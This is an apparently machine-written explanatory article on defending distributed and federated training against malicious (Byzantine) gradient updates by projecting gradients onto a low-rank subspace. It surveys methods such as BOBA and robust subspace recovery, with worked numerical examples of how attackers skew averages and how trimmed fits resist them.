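# Filtering malicious updates in distributed training by projecting gradients onto a low-rank subspace

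## What is a Byzantine update, and what does a truncated SVD do to a set of gradients?

Subspace filtering is a family of defences for distributed machine learning, the practice of training one model on many computers at once. A central server combines contributions from the participants, some of which may be false. The defences assume that honest contributions differ in only a few directions, even though each is a list of perhaps millions of numbers. If the server can find those directions, usually with a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), it can remove or reject whatever points elsewhere.

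### One round of training

A model has d adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector w. Training lowers the loss, a measure of the model's error on examples, by moving w in small steps against the gradient, the vector of d slopes that points where the loss rises fastest. When n clients share the work, a round runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current w to every client.
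2. Client i computes a gradient gᵢ on its own data, usually on a small random batch of it, and sends gᵢ back.
3. The server turns the n gradients into a single vector with an aggregation rule. The ordinary rule is the average.
4. The server subtracts a small multiple of that vector from w, and the next round begins.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) wrote *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* mainly with industrial computing clusters in mind. In federated learning, each client owns its data and never shares it, so the server cannot check a gradient against the data used to compute it. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, mention keyboard prediction on phones and medical imaging across institutions as examples.

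A Byzantine client is one that may send any vector. The term comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine failure means arbitrary behaviour by a machine rather than a simple crash. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) lists hardware malfunctions and poisoned data as causes, alongside malice. *Flag Aggregator* (Almasi, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model by averaging gradients from 15 clients, up to three of which sent uniformly random gradients. Accuracy dropped heavily with just one faulty client.

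A deliberate attacker can do better than random. Suppose the last client wants the average to equal some vector u of its choosing. It sends nu − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁), and the server computes

(1/n) · [g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁ + nu − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁)] = u.

Suppose a model has one parameter and four clients. Three honest clients send gradients of 2, 3 and 4, and the attacker wants the average to be −10. The attacker sends −49, which makes the sum −40 and the average −10. Blanchard and colleagues prove that an attacker can do this to any weighted sum with non-zero weights, so fixed reweighting does not help unless the server already knows whose weight to set to zero. An attacker who cannot see the other gradients will miss the exact target, but can still move the average arbitrarily far by sending a long enough vector.

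### What the attackers may do

The usual threat model allows up to f of the n clients to be Byzantine. These clients can send any vectors they choose and may coordinate. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that they know the aggregation rule and see the honest gradients before choosing, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) likewise assumes full knowledge and collaboration. The server is reliable but does not know how many clients are attackers, so its operator sets f in advance as the largest number the rule should withstand. Attackers must also be a minority, because once they make up half of the clients, the server cannot tell from the gradients alone which half is honest.

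Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, concede that an all-seeing attacker has "limited practical significance" and use it as a worst case. Their experiments suggest that how much the extra knowledge helps an attacker depends a good deal on the defence. Against Multi-Krum, which averages a set of gradients lying close to their neighbours, their attack on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits reduced accuracy by 14.9 points when the attacker knew both the honest gradients and the rule, and by 14.4 when it knew neither. Against Krum, which keeps a single such gradient, the corresponding losses on a dataset of characters sorted by writer were 30.0 and 1.9 points. Relying on the attacker's ignorance is therefore risky, and it is sensible to design defences for the worst case.

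### Identical and skewed data

Most of the early theory assumes that all clients draw their examples from the same distribution. Every honest gradient is then an estimate of the same vector, and the estimates differ only because of random sampling. The typical size of these differences is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. This limits the harm attackers can do because, as *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) points out, when clients share a distribution, attackers can only exploit the noise in the honest gradients.

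Real clients rarely fit the assumption. A phone holds its owner's habits, and a hospital's scans reflect the patients of its region. Bao and He (2022), in *BOBA*, the most fully worked-out of the subspace methods, separate the two sources of disagreement. Write E for the expectation over a client's random draw of examples, and μ for the mean of the honest gradients. Then for any honest client

gᵢ − Eμ = (gᵢ − Egᵢ) + (Egᵢ − Eμ).

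The first bracket is the inner deviation, the sampling noise around the client's own expected gradient. The second is the outer deviation, the distance and direction from that expected gradient to the global mean. Bao and He bound their sizes by ε and δ. The outer deviation is zero when clients have identical data, but skewed data makes it nonzero, and increasing the batch size does not shrink it.

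The method deals specifically with label skew, where clients hold different proportions of the classes but examples of any given class look alike across clients. For example, if one client has only cat photographs and another has only dog photographs, their gradients pull the model in different directions, even though both are legitimate.

Skew of this kind makes honest clients look like outliers even without an attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a minimal example. An odd number of clients hold the values +1 and −1 alternately, so the true mean is close to zero, and this correct answer is a value that no client holds. The median is +1 or −1, whichever is more common, and Krum also returns one of these two values.

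They then trained on MNIST with 20 clients and no attackers, using classes of very unequal size. Plain averaging reached about 98.8% accuracy whether the clients' data were identical or skewed. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each parameter separately, fell from 97.7% on identical data to 80.4% on skewed data, because the model had in effect learned only the two or three most common classes. Centred clipping, a robust rule that shortens large deviations without dropping any client, stayed at 98.8%. Robust rules lose accuracy here when they rely on there being a typical client, because the clients' data differ too much for one to exist.

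Wide variation among honest gradients also helps attackers, because a false gradient can be far from all of them without standing out. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (2023) tested several rules on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with 20% Byzantine clients and found that some admitted significantly more false gradients when the data were skewed.

Distance is therefore a poor guide to which updates are malicious when clients' data is skewed, and direction may be a better one. The cat client's and dog client's gradients are far apart, but clients with mixtures of the two classes have expected gradients on the straight line between them. More generally, Bao and He show that with c classes, honest clients' expected gradients differ along at most c − 1 dimensions.

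### From a set of gradients to a subspace

To find such directions, the server puts the gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix G with d rows and n columns. It computes their mean m and subtracts it from every column. This step, centring, moves the cloud of gradients to the origin, so that what remains is only how the clients differ. The SVD then writes the centred matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

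G − m1ᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

Here 1 is a column of n ones. The singular directions uₖ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the d-dimensional space of gradients. Each vₖ has one entry per client, and σₖ times the i-th entry is how far client i's gradient lies from the mean along uₖ. The square of the singular value σₖ is the sum of the clients' squared distances from the mean along uₖ, so σₖ measures the total spread in that direction. At most n − 1 singular values are nonzero, however large d is, because the n centred columns sum to zero.

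Truncation to rank r keeps the first r pieces and drops the rest. The r directions, as the columns of a matrix U, define a flat r-dimensional surface through m, which is a line if r = 1 and a plane if r = 2. This surface is an affine subspace, meaning that it need not pass through the origin. Lerman and Maunu (2018), in *An Overview of Robust Subspace Recovery*, recall that among all subspaces of that dimension, this one has the smallest sum of squared perpendicular distances to the data. They also recall that the minimizer is unique only if the last singular value kept differs from the first one dropped, which is why the gap between these values is so important to the theory.

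Any gradient g, whether or not it took part in the fit, has a nearest point on this surface, its projection:

Π(g) = UUᵀ(g − m) + m.

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean, computes r coordinates with Uᵀ, turns them back into a d-dimensional vector with U, and adds the mean back. The residual, g − Π(g), is the part of g that the projection removes. It is perpendicular to the subspace, and its length is the distance from g to the subspace.

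For example, in two dimensions, four honest gradients at (1, 3.1), (2, 2.9), (4, 2.9) and (5, 3.1) lie close to a horizontal line at height 3. After subtracting their mean, (3, 3), the first singular direction is horizontal with σ₁ ≈ 3.16, and the second is vertical with σ₂ = 0.2. Projecting onto the line through the mean in the first direction moves each honest gradient by only 0.1. The same projection moves a false gradient from (4, 9) to (4, 3), a residual of length 6, but doesn't change a false gradient at (40, 3), because it already lies on the line.

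### Three uses of a subspace

A server can replace every gradient with its projection and average the results. Almasi and colleagues do this, without centring, in a subspace they find by repeated, reweighted SVDs. Every client still contributes to the average, which suits skewed data. But averaging the projections gives the same vector as projecting the average, so the server removes only the part of the damage orthogonal to the subspace. If m and U come from an ordinary centred SVD of all n gradients, the average of the projections is m itself, the plain average that the attacker has already corrupted, so this method helps only when the server obtains the subspace in some other way.

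The server can instead discard gradients with large residuals. Tripathi and colleagues fit a subspace to the aggregated updates of earlier rounds and set a threshold at the 98th percentile of those updates' residuals. They use Krum inside the subspace to choose candidates, then drop those whose residuals exceed the threshold. Discarding a client's gradient removes both its component in the subspace and its residual. The filter may also discard gradients from an honest client with unusually noisy data.

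The third option treats the leading direction as the suspicious one. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reason that a false update does damage only if it deviates strongly from the honest ones along some direction, and that such a deviation will show up as variance there. Their rule, called divide-and-conquer, gives each client the score ⟨gᵢ − m, u₁⟩², its squared distance from the mean along the first singular direction, and drops the clients with the highest scores. (They work on random subsets of the coordinates to keep the cost down.)

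Discarding by residual and discarding by score can give opposite verdicts on the same gradients. Take the four honest gradients above, add a false fifth, and fit the line to all five:

| False gradient | Its residual | Largest honest residual | Its score | Largest honest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 9) | 0.39 | 2.01 | 23.5 | 2.6 |
| (4, 4) | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 4.8 |

The gradient at (4, 9) is far enough away to swing the fitted line from horizontal to an angle of 76 degrees. The line now runs close to the attacker and misses the honest clients, so filtering on residuals would remove an honest client, while filtering on the score would remove the attacker. The gradient at (4, 4) tilts the line by less than five degrees. In this case, filtering on residuals would remove the attacker, but filtering on the score would remove the honest client at (1, 3.1) because it sits at the far end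 of the honest line, as some honest client always does under skew.

### The circularity

In the first row of the table, the residual filter failed because the line was fitted to gradients that included the attacker's. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so it can't find the subspace by running an ordinary SVD on their gradients alone. It would need that subspace for the residuals to reveal every attacker far from it.

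This problem also arises in statistics. In *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010) study a set of points, most of which lie on an unknown low-dimensional subspace while the rest can lie anywhere. They aim to recover the subspace and identify the outliers, and they note that a single corrupted point can make an ordinary SVD fit arbitrarily bad.

A truncated SVD minimizes the sum of squared distances, so a single distant gradient can dominate the fit. Bao and He imagine n honest gradients spread evenly along the horizontal axis between −1 and 1, and one false gradient at (100n, 100n). A line along the axis would fit the honest gradients perfectly but leave a squared distance of 10,000n² to the false one. The diagonal y = x passes through the false gradient, and the honest gradients' squared distances from it add up to less than n/2. The SVD therefore fits a line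 very close to the diagonal. The server has to exclude the false gradient to find the right line, but it can't identify that gradient by its residual, which is its distance from the right line, until it has found the line.

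## Why would honest gradients lie near a low-dimensional subspace?

A server can only look for the right line if the honest gradients lie close to one. Under label skew they do, whatever the model's architecture or the shape of the loss, because a gradient is an average over examples. If a client's data is a mixture of classes, its expected gradient is the same mixture of the classes' gradients.

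### Mixtures of classes

Let Q(z) be the distribution of examples of class z, and pᵢ(z) the share of class z in client i's data. Under label skew, all clients have the same Q(z), so client i draws its examples from

Pᵢ = pᵢ(1)·Q(1) + … + pᵢ(c)·Q(c),

where the shares are non-negative and add up to one. Let γ(z) be the expected gradient on examples of class z. All clients compute gradients at the same parameters w, so γ(z) is the same vector for all of them. Averaging over a mixture gives the mixture of the averages:

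Egᵢ = pᵢ(1)·γ(1) + … + pᵢ(c)·γ(c).

Since the shares add up to one, the last of them is one minus the rest, and the sum becomes

Egᵢ = γ(c) + pᵢ(1)·[γ(1) − γ(c)] + … + pᵢ(c−1)·[γ(c−1) − γ(c)].

The right-hand side is a fixed point plus a combination of c − 1 fixed directions. A client's data determines only how far its expected gradient goes along each direction. With ten classes there are nine directions, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

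With two classes, the expected gradients lie on a line segment. Take a model with three parameters, and suppose that cat photographs give an expected gradient of (4, 0, 2) and dog photographs (0, 2, −2). A client with 75% cats then has the expected gradient

0.75·(4, 0, 2) + 0.25·(0, 2, −2) = (3, 0.5, 1),

a quarter of the way from the cat gradient to the dog gradient.

With a third class, the possible expected gradients form a triangle instead of a segment. If bird photographs give (2, −2, 0), a client with half cats, a quarter dogs and a quarter birds has the expected gradient (2.5, 0, 0.5). The three class gradients, and therefore all their mixtures, lie in the plane where the first coordinate minus the third equals 2. For (5, 1, 0) that difference is 5, so no mixture of the three classes can produce it.

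The segment and the triangle are simplices, and four classes would give a tetrahedron. Bao and He call the set of all possible mixtures the honest simplex. They call the flat surface that extends it in every direction the honest subspace. The vector (6, −1, 4) lies in the example's plane but outside the triangle, because a client would need data that was 150% cats and −50% dogs to produce it.

The server is trying to estimate the expected mean of the honest gradients. This mean also lies in the simplex, because it mixes the class gradients in proportion to the clients' average class shares, so projecting it onto the true honest subspace leaves it unchanged. But the class gradients depend on w, so the simplex moves after every update, and a subspace fitted in one round may not suit the next.

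The number c − 1 is an upper limit. If every client has as many dogs as birds and only the share of cats varies, the expected gradients lie on a line even with three classes. The limit is uninformative once c reaches the number of clients, n, since any n points fit in n − 1 dimensions. This is usual in language modelling, where every entry in the vocabulary is a class.

Bao and He note that the mixture components can correspond to values of any hidden variable z, not just classes, as long as each component has the same distribution for every client. For example, if hospitals used the same three types of scanner in different proportions, their expected gradients would lie in a triangle. If the hospitals also differed in their proportions of ten diagnoses, there could be up to 30 combinations of scanner and diagnosis, and the simplex could have up to 29 dimensions. With a single component,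 all clients have the same data distribution and the simplex is a point.

### A check on handwritten digits

Bao and He tested the prediction on MNIST, which has ten classes. They sorted the 60,000 training images by label, cut them into 200 equal pieces and gave two to each of 100 honest clients, so that most clients had images of only one or two digits. The model was a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each and about 200,000 parameters. They then ran a principal component analysis on the clients' gradients. This is the same as the centred SVD, and its components are the singular directions.

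When the clients' data was skewed, the first nine components contained most of the variance, as the derivation predicts. Those nine also had far more variance than when the clients had identically distributed data. In that case, the variances were small, and no direction had much more variance than the others.

The comparison shows that the low-rank structure comes from differences between the clients' data, since the network and task are the same in both cases and the nine directions appear only when the data differ. If the clients' data are identical, a server that asks an SVD for nine directions will still get nine, but sampling noise will determine them. Subspace filtering therefore has the most structure to use under strong label skew, where rules that look for a typical client do worst. This is a single experiment on an easy dataset, but the algebra behind the result doesn't depend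 on the dataset.

### Gradients over the course of training

A well-known result about neural networks sounds similar and involves the same number. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, tracked how the gradient changes during training and compared it with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian's leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. In classification with c classes, about c of the Hessian's eigenvalues are much larger than the rest.

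They trained a fully connected network on MNIST and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and measured what fraction of the gradient's squared length lay in the space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors. The fraction started small and soon rose to nearly one. This space changed little over hundreds of steps, whereas the space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors changed quickly. The top space was stable with up to nine eigenvectors and less stable from ten onwards, so c − 1 again seems to be the natural dimension.

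But Gur-Ari and colleagues follow one vector, the gradient on the whole training set, through many steps. The simplex describes many clients' gradients at a single step, after the server has subtracted their mean, which is essentially the vector Gur-Ari and colleagues follow. Either claim can hold without the other. For example, if all clients have identical data, their mean gradient may stay in a tiny subspace throughout training while the differences between clients are only noise.

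In federated learning, too, gradients from successive passes over the data may span a low-rank space. *Recycling Model Updates in Federated Learning* (2022) tests this hypothesis by counting the principal components needed to explain 95% and 99% of the gradients' variance, and uses the result to let devices send a single number instead of a gradient in most rounds. The filter of Tripathi and colleagues fits its subspace to past rounds, so it also relies on gradients staying near a similar subspace over time. They recommend 20 to 100 dimensions for convolutional networks, a range unrelated to the number of classes.

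### The dominant subspace may not be where learning happens

Training can stall when updates are restricted to a small subspace, even if that subspace contains nearly all of the gradient. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) showed this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained a fully connected network on MNIST images, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on movie-review sentences, using a small subset of each dataset. Once the gradient was at least 95% aligned with the dominant subspace, which is spanned by the top c Hessian eigenvectors, they projected every update onto that subspace, recomputing it at each step. The training loss stopped falling, and in the long run it rose slowly. When they instead removed the dominant part of each update and kept only the small remainder, training went on as well as before.

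At the switch, the convolutional network had reached a training accuracy of about 53% and the transformer 69%, so the models had not finished learning. Projection onto the dominant subspace also stopped progress with momentum and with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter.

Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss shaped like a narrow valley, such as

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²).

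In a valley-shaped loss, the walls are steep in the x direction and the floor slopes gently towards the minimum in the y direction. Noise from small batches keeps pushing the model slightly up the walls. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely across the valley, although nearly all of the remaining distance to the minimum is along it. Projecting the gradient onto the steep direction keeps only the movement across the valley, so the model stops progressing towards the minimum. In experiments, switching from small batches to the full dataset, with a small step size, made the gradient's alignment with the steep directions vanish almost at once, and restoring the small batches brought it back. Full-batch training with large step sizes also shows the alignment, because the model bounces between the walls, and projection stops progress there too.

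Networks can train well in some low-dimensional subspaces. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that a network confined to either of two subspaces, of about 750 and 1,000 dimensions, reached nearly the same test loss as with ordinary training, while confinement to a third region, the bulk, prevented progress. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, because the two papers define "bulk" differently. Song and colleagues use it for everything outside the dominant Hessian directions, while the 2024 Jacobian paper defines it by how the trained parameters respond to changes in the initial ones.

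The objection is serious for any defence that projects updates onto the directions of steepest curvature, or onto those in which past gradients varied most, because a small but steady component outside those directions may account for most of the training progress. It doesn't apply to projection onto the true honest subspace, because the honest simplex contains the whole expected mean gradient, including any small component along the valley floor. If the server fits the wrong subspace, however, projection could still remove part of that gradient.

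### The gradient of a single layer

The claim that gradients are low-rank has a third meaning in work on large language models. The gradient of a layer's weight matrix is a matrix of the same shape, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GaLore* that it becomes low-rank during training. Their method projects the gradient onto its leading r singular directions, which it recomputes every few hundred steps, and runs the optimizer on the resulting smaller matrix. This cut optimizer memory by up to 65.5% and, together with other savings, made it possible to pre-train a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

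Their theory proves less than the general claim that gradients are low-rank. It bounds the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one, and it assumes that gradients have a particular form whose coefficients stay constant for a while. Under these conditions the stable rank falls exponentially towards a limit, but their general bound on that limit is half the full dimension. They get a rank of one only by assuming additional structure.

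Clients' updates don't necessarily lie near a low-dimensional subspace just because each update is a low-rank matrix. Suppose that a layer has a 2 × 2 weight matrix and that each of four clients sends a matrix with a single 1, each in a different position, and zeros elsewhere. All four matrices have rank one, but as vectors of four numbers they span the whole four-dimensional space. Conversely, if the clients send one, two, three and four times the identity matrix, every matrix has full rank but the four vectors lie on a line. A subspace filter needs the vectors from different clients to lie near a shared low-dimensional subspace, and low-rank layers don't provide this.

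Even within a layer, recent measurements on large models support only a limited version of the claim. *Spectra* (2026) examines the gradient of one deep layer in Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, at several stages of training. About 1.5% of the directions have singular values 10 to 100 times larger than the rest, which form a long, smooth tail. The tail is not negligible. According to *Fira* (2024), GaLore performs worse than it could because it discards the gradient information outside its subspace. *GaLore 2* (2025), a follow-up for large-scale pre-training, still lists the mechanics of subspace updates as an open question.

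*No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) tests whether the leading gradient directions are a property of the model or depend on the batch. It splits a batch in two at the same training step, computes the top 128 singular directions of a layer's gradient from each half, and compares them. In a model with 160 million parameters, only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible. The subspaces from the two halves differed almost as much as subspaces computed a full refresh interval apart (0.73 against 0.74 of the maximum possible distance), so most of the subspace's apparent movement over time was sampling noise. The 128th singular value was only about 0.5% larger than the 129th, so there was no clear gap to determine where the subspace should end.

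The pattern held in all ten language models Thomas tested, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Within one family of models, the reproducible core shrank from about 50 directions at 70 million parameters to about 21 at 6.9 billion. Averaging N gradients in a larger batch shrank the tail only in proportion to 1/N^(1/4), whereas pure noise should shrink in proportion to 1/√N. He takes this as evidence that much of the tail is real signal spread over very many directions. He argues that GaLore still works because almost any subspace that includes the few dominant directions captures a similar share of the gradient.

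His experiment has no clients and doesn't directly test the effect of label skew. But two halves of a batch are much like two honest clients with identical data, and in large language models the gradients of such clients would share only a few dozen leading directions in each layer. Filtering client updates by subspace would also require evidence about how clients differ, which work on GaLore doesn't provide.

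### When the simplex argument fails

The derivation assumes that examples of a class look alike everywhere. If they don't, each client has its own class gradients γᵢ(z), and its expected gradient becomes the earlier mixture plus an extra term:

pᵢ(1)·[γᵢ(1) − γ(1)] + … + pᵢ(c)·[γᵢ(c) − γ(c)].

Suppose the client with 75% cats took its dog pictures in snow, and they give a gradient of (0, 2, 1) instead of (0, 2, −2). Its expected gradient moves from (3, 0.5, 1) to (3, 0.5, 1.75), which is about 0.53 away from the plane of the three classes. A larger batch size will not reduce this distance. If every client's data differs in its own way, the n expected gradients can span n − 1 dimensions, and a filter that allows only c − 1 will treat some honest differences as errors. The server could handle a few shared styles by counting each combination of class and style as a component.

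A looser assumption may still hold in such cases. *Robust Distributed Gradient Aggregation Using Projections onto Gradient Manifolds* (Kim, 2024) assumes that the gradients of differing clients have the structure of a manifold, which may be curved. The method judges each gradient by projecting it within subspaces defined by its nearest neighbours, so it doesn't need one flat surface for all clients. It also gives no prediction like c − 1 for the number of dimensions.

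Local training also breaks the argument. To save communication, many federated systems let each client take several steps on its own data before it sends the total change in its parameters. All clients compute their first gradient at the shared w, but each computes the next at a point that depends on its own data. Suppose the loss is ½(x − 1)² on one class and ½(y − 1)² on another, and clients start from (0, 0) with a step size of ½. After one step, a client with only the first class is at (0.5, 0), a client with only the second is at (0, 0.5), and a client with equal shares is at (0.25, 0.25), halfway between them. After two steps, they are at (0.75, 0), (0, 0.75) and (0.4375, 0.4375). The halfway point is now (0.375, 0.375), so the mixed client is no longer on the line through the other two.

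The second step multiplies the class shares by one another, which bends the line into a parabola. With quadratic losses and c classes, two local steps can spread the honest updates over up to c(c + 1)/2 − 1 dimensions. For ten classes, that is 54 dimensions instead of nine. The bend is slight when the steps are small. Bao and He avoid the problem by having each client send one gradient, computed at the shared parameters. They note that with several local steps, differences in data make the updates diverge.

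Small batches don't change the simplex, but their sampling noise makes it harder to detect. Some of this noise stays within the subspace. For example, if a client has equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, a batch of four contains two of each with probability only 3/8, and the other mixtures move the batch's gradient along the line between the two class gradients. The rest of the noise comes from differences among photographs within each class. It can point in any of the d directions, so it pushes the gradient off the line.

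If the skew is mild and the batches are small, the noise can be as large as the distances between the clients' expected gradients. The leading singular directions then depend largely on which examples the clients happened to draw. The theory therefore requires the singular values of the honest expected gradients to be large compared with the noise.

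## How can the honest subspace be estimated when some gradients are malicious?

An example with seven clients shows how an ordinary SVD fails and how a server can avoid the failure. Suppose a model has three parameters and the data has two classes, with expected gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A client with a share p of its data in the first class sends (p, 1 − p, 0). Five honest clients have p = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so their gradients are evenly spaced along a line segment with mean (0.5, 0.5, 0). Two Byzantine clients both send (0.5, 0.5, 10). With two classes the honest subspace is a line, so the server fits a subspace of rank one.

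### The SVD fits the attack

The mean of all seven gradients is (0.5, 0.5, 2.86). Along the third axis, the honest clients are 2.86 below this mean and the attackers 7.14 above it, which gives a singular value of

√(5 · 2.86² + 2 · 7.14²) ≈ 11.95.

Along the honest line, the attackers are exactly at the mean, and the honest clients are at distances of 0.71, 0.35, 0, 0.35 and 0.71 from it. The singular value in this direction is

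√(2 · 0.71² + 2 · 0.35²) ≈ 1.12.

The SVD therefore keeps the third axis and drops the honest direction. Its line runs vertically through the attackers and through the middle of the honest segment:

| Client | Gradient | Distance from the SVD's line | Distance from the honest line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, p = 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Honest, p = 0.25 | (0.25, 0.75, 0) | 0.35 | 0 |
| Honest, p = 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0 |
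| Honest, p = 0.75 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.35 | 0 |
| Honest, p = 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Byzantine (each of two) | (0.5, 0.5, 10) | 0 | 10 |

If the server projects every gradient onto the SVD's line, all five honest gradients become (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the false gradients do not change. The average is still (0.5, 0.5, 2.86), so the projection does nothing against the attack.

Discarding the two gradients with the largest residuals makes things worse. The server would drop the honest clients with p = 0 and p = 1 and average the other five to get (0.5, 0.5, 4). Keeping a second singular direction doesn't help either, because all seven gradients lie in one vertical plane, so every residual would be zero.

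The attackers don't need to go as far as 10. If both send (0.5, 0.5, h), the singular value along the third axis is about 1.2h, which exceeds 1.12 once h is above 0.94. The honest segment is 1.41 long, so the false gradients can determine the fitted subspace while being closer to the honest mean than the two most different honest gradients are to each other.

### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians call this task robust subspace recovery. In Lerman and Maunu's terms, the honest gradients are the inliers and the malicious ones are the outliers.

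One remedy is to stop squaring the distances. *Robust Subspace Learning* (2017) describes an estimator that minimizes the plain sum

‖g₁ − Π(g₁)‖ + … + ‖gₙ − Π(gₙ)‖.

A gradient ten times as far from the subspace then counts ten times as much, instead of a hundred times. The minimum is hard to find because the set of projections is not convex. For example, averaging the projections onto two different lines does not give a projection onto a line. One algorithm, Geometric Median Subspace, avoids this problem by searching a larger, convex set of matrices and computing the subspace from the eigenvectors of the best one.

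This remedy isn't enough for the seven clients. The estimator is usually stated for subspaces through the origin, but the same sum can be computed for any line. For the honest line it is 20, because each attacker is 10 away. For the vertical line it is 2.12, the sum of the honest clients' distances, so the vertical line still has the smaller sum. Even with a single attacker, the honest line's sum would be 10, which is still larger than 2.12. The honest line's sum keeps growing as the attackers move away, while the vertical line's sum stays the same however high they are. A method that is robust to distant attackers has to stop counting them once they are far enough away.

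### The trimmed reconstruction loss

Bao and He leave the f worst-fitting gradients out of the sum altogether. Their method, BOBA, looks for a subspace P of dimension c − 1 and a set of n − f gradients that together minimize

r₁‖g₁ − Π(g₁)‖² + … + rₙ‖gₙ − Π(gₙ)‖²,

where Π is the projection onto P, each rᵢ is 0 or 1, and the rᵢ add up to n − f. They call this the trimmed reconstruction loss. For any fixed subspace, the best choice is to keep the n − f gradients closest to it, so the loss of a subspace is the sum of its n − f smallest squared residuals.

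The threat model allows at most f Byzantine clients, so at least n − f gradients are honest and should lie near the honest subspace. The server therefore fits the subspace to n − f gradients. If there are fewer than f attackers, the fit also leaves out some honest gradients. In the MNIST experiment with 100 honest clients and 15 attackers, for example, f was 16, so the server fitted the subspace to 99 gradients. Leaving an honest gradient out of the fit does little harm, because the client can still contribute to the update.

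Trimming reverses the verdict on the seven clients:

| Line | Sum of all seven squared distances | Trimmed loss (five smallest) |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical, through the attackers | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Honest line | 200 | 0 |

Moving the second line up to pass through the mean of all seven gradients would reduce its loss from 200 to 142.9, still far more than 1.25. The trimmed loss of the honest line is zero no matter how far away the attackers are.

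### Searching every subset

The server could run a truncated SVD on every set of n − f gradients and keep the subspace with the smallest loss. This brute-force search is certain to find the global minimum. With seven clients and f = 2, there are 21 sets, and only the set of five honest gradients lies on a line.

The number of sets grows exponentially when f is a fixed fraction of n. For 115 clients and f = 16, there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ sets, so a single training step would take almost 500 years at a billion SVDs a second.

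A cleverer algorithm could avoid checking every set, but it could probably tolerate only a limited share of outliers. *Algorithms and Hardness for Robust Subspace Recovery* (Hardt and Moitra, 2012) gives an efficient algorithm that finds a subspace if the fraction of points in it is larger than its dimension divided by the dimension of the whole space. The paper also shows that tolerating any more outliers is as hard as small-set expansion, a graph problem that researchers conjecture to be intractable.

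Their subspaces pass through the origin, so the honest line counts as part of a plane, which has two of the three dimensions. More than two thirds of the gradients would have to lie in that plane. Five out of seven do, but a third attacker would reduce the share to five out of eight, which is below the threshold. For a network with 200,000 parameters and ten classes, the threshold is only one in 20,000. Outliers that point in unrelated directions are easy to identify in so many dimensions because, without noise, only the honest gradients are linearly dependent on one another.

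Attackers who cooperate can also create such dependence. Suppose the five honest clients have p = 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 instead. The honest line still contains five gradients, but so does the vertical line, which passes through the gradients of three honest clients and both attackers. Both lines have a trimmed loss of zero, and the seven gradients alone give no way to tell which line is honest. With a little noise in the honest gradients, either line could have the smaller loss, so even an exhaustive search might return the attackers' line.

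Guarantees for subspace recovery need a condition that rules out coincidental linear dependence involving outliers. *RANSAC Algorithms for Subspace Recovery and Subspace Clustering* (2017) assumes that the outliers are in general position, so a set of points no larger than the dimension of the space is linearly dependent only if it contains enough inliers to be dependent by themselves. This assumption is reasonable for accidental errors, but two attackers can violate it by sending the same vector.

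In their analysis of BOBA, Bao and He assume that the expected gradients of any n − 2f honest clients determine the whole honest subspace. They need this because the n − f gradients closest to a subspace may include up to f attackers, which leaves at least n − 2f honest ones. In the original example, n − 2f is three, and any three of the five honest gradients determine the line. In the modified example, the three clients with p = 0.5 determine only a point, so the attackers can choose the direction of the line.

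### How BOBA finds the subspace

BOBA replaces the exhaustive search with a sequence of refits, starting from a small set of trusted, labelled examples on the server. Bao and He published the method at the AISTATS conference in 2024 with Jun Wu as a third author, and the abstract of that version still presents a method with two stages. The first stage, as they set it out in 2022, finds the subspace:

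1. The server computes one gradient for each class from its own examples, at the same parameters w that it sent to the clients.
2. It fits a subspace of dimension c − 1 through these c server gradients.
3. It measures the distance of every client's gradient from the subspace and selects the n − f closest.
4. It fits a new subspace to the selected gradients with a truncated SVD, centred on their own mean.
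5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the result stops changing.
6. It projects all n gradients onto the final subspace, including those it left out of the fit.

The server gradients are a natural starting point because the expected gradients of single classes are the corners of the honest simplex. In effect, the server has c extra clients that are certain to be honest, each with examples of one class. It needs only a few examples of each class. Bao and He used 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 30 for AG-News, a dataset of news articles in four categories.

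This starting point avoids the circular dependency between finding the subspace and identifying the attackers. The server chooses its first subspace without using any client's gradient, so attackers cannot influence it. They can affect later fits only if their gradients are among the n − f closest.

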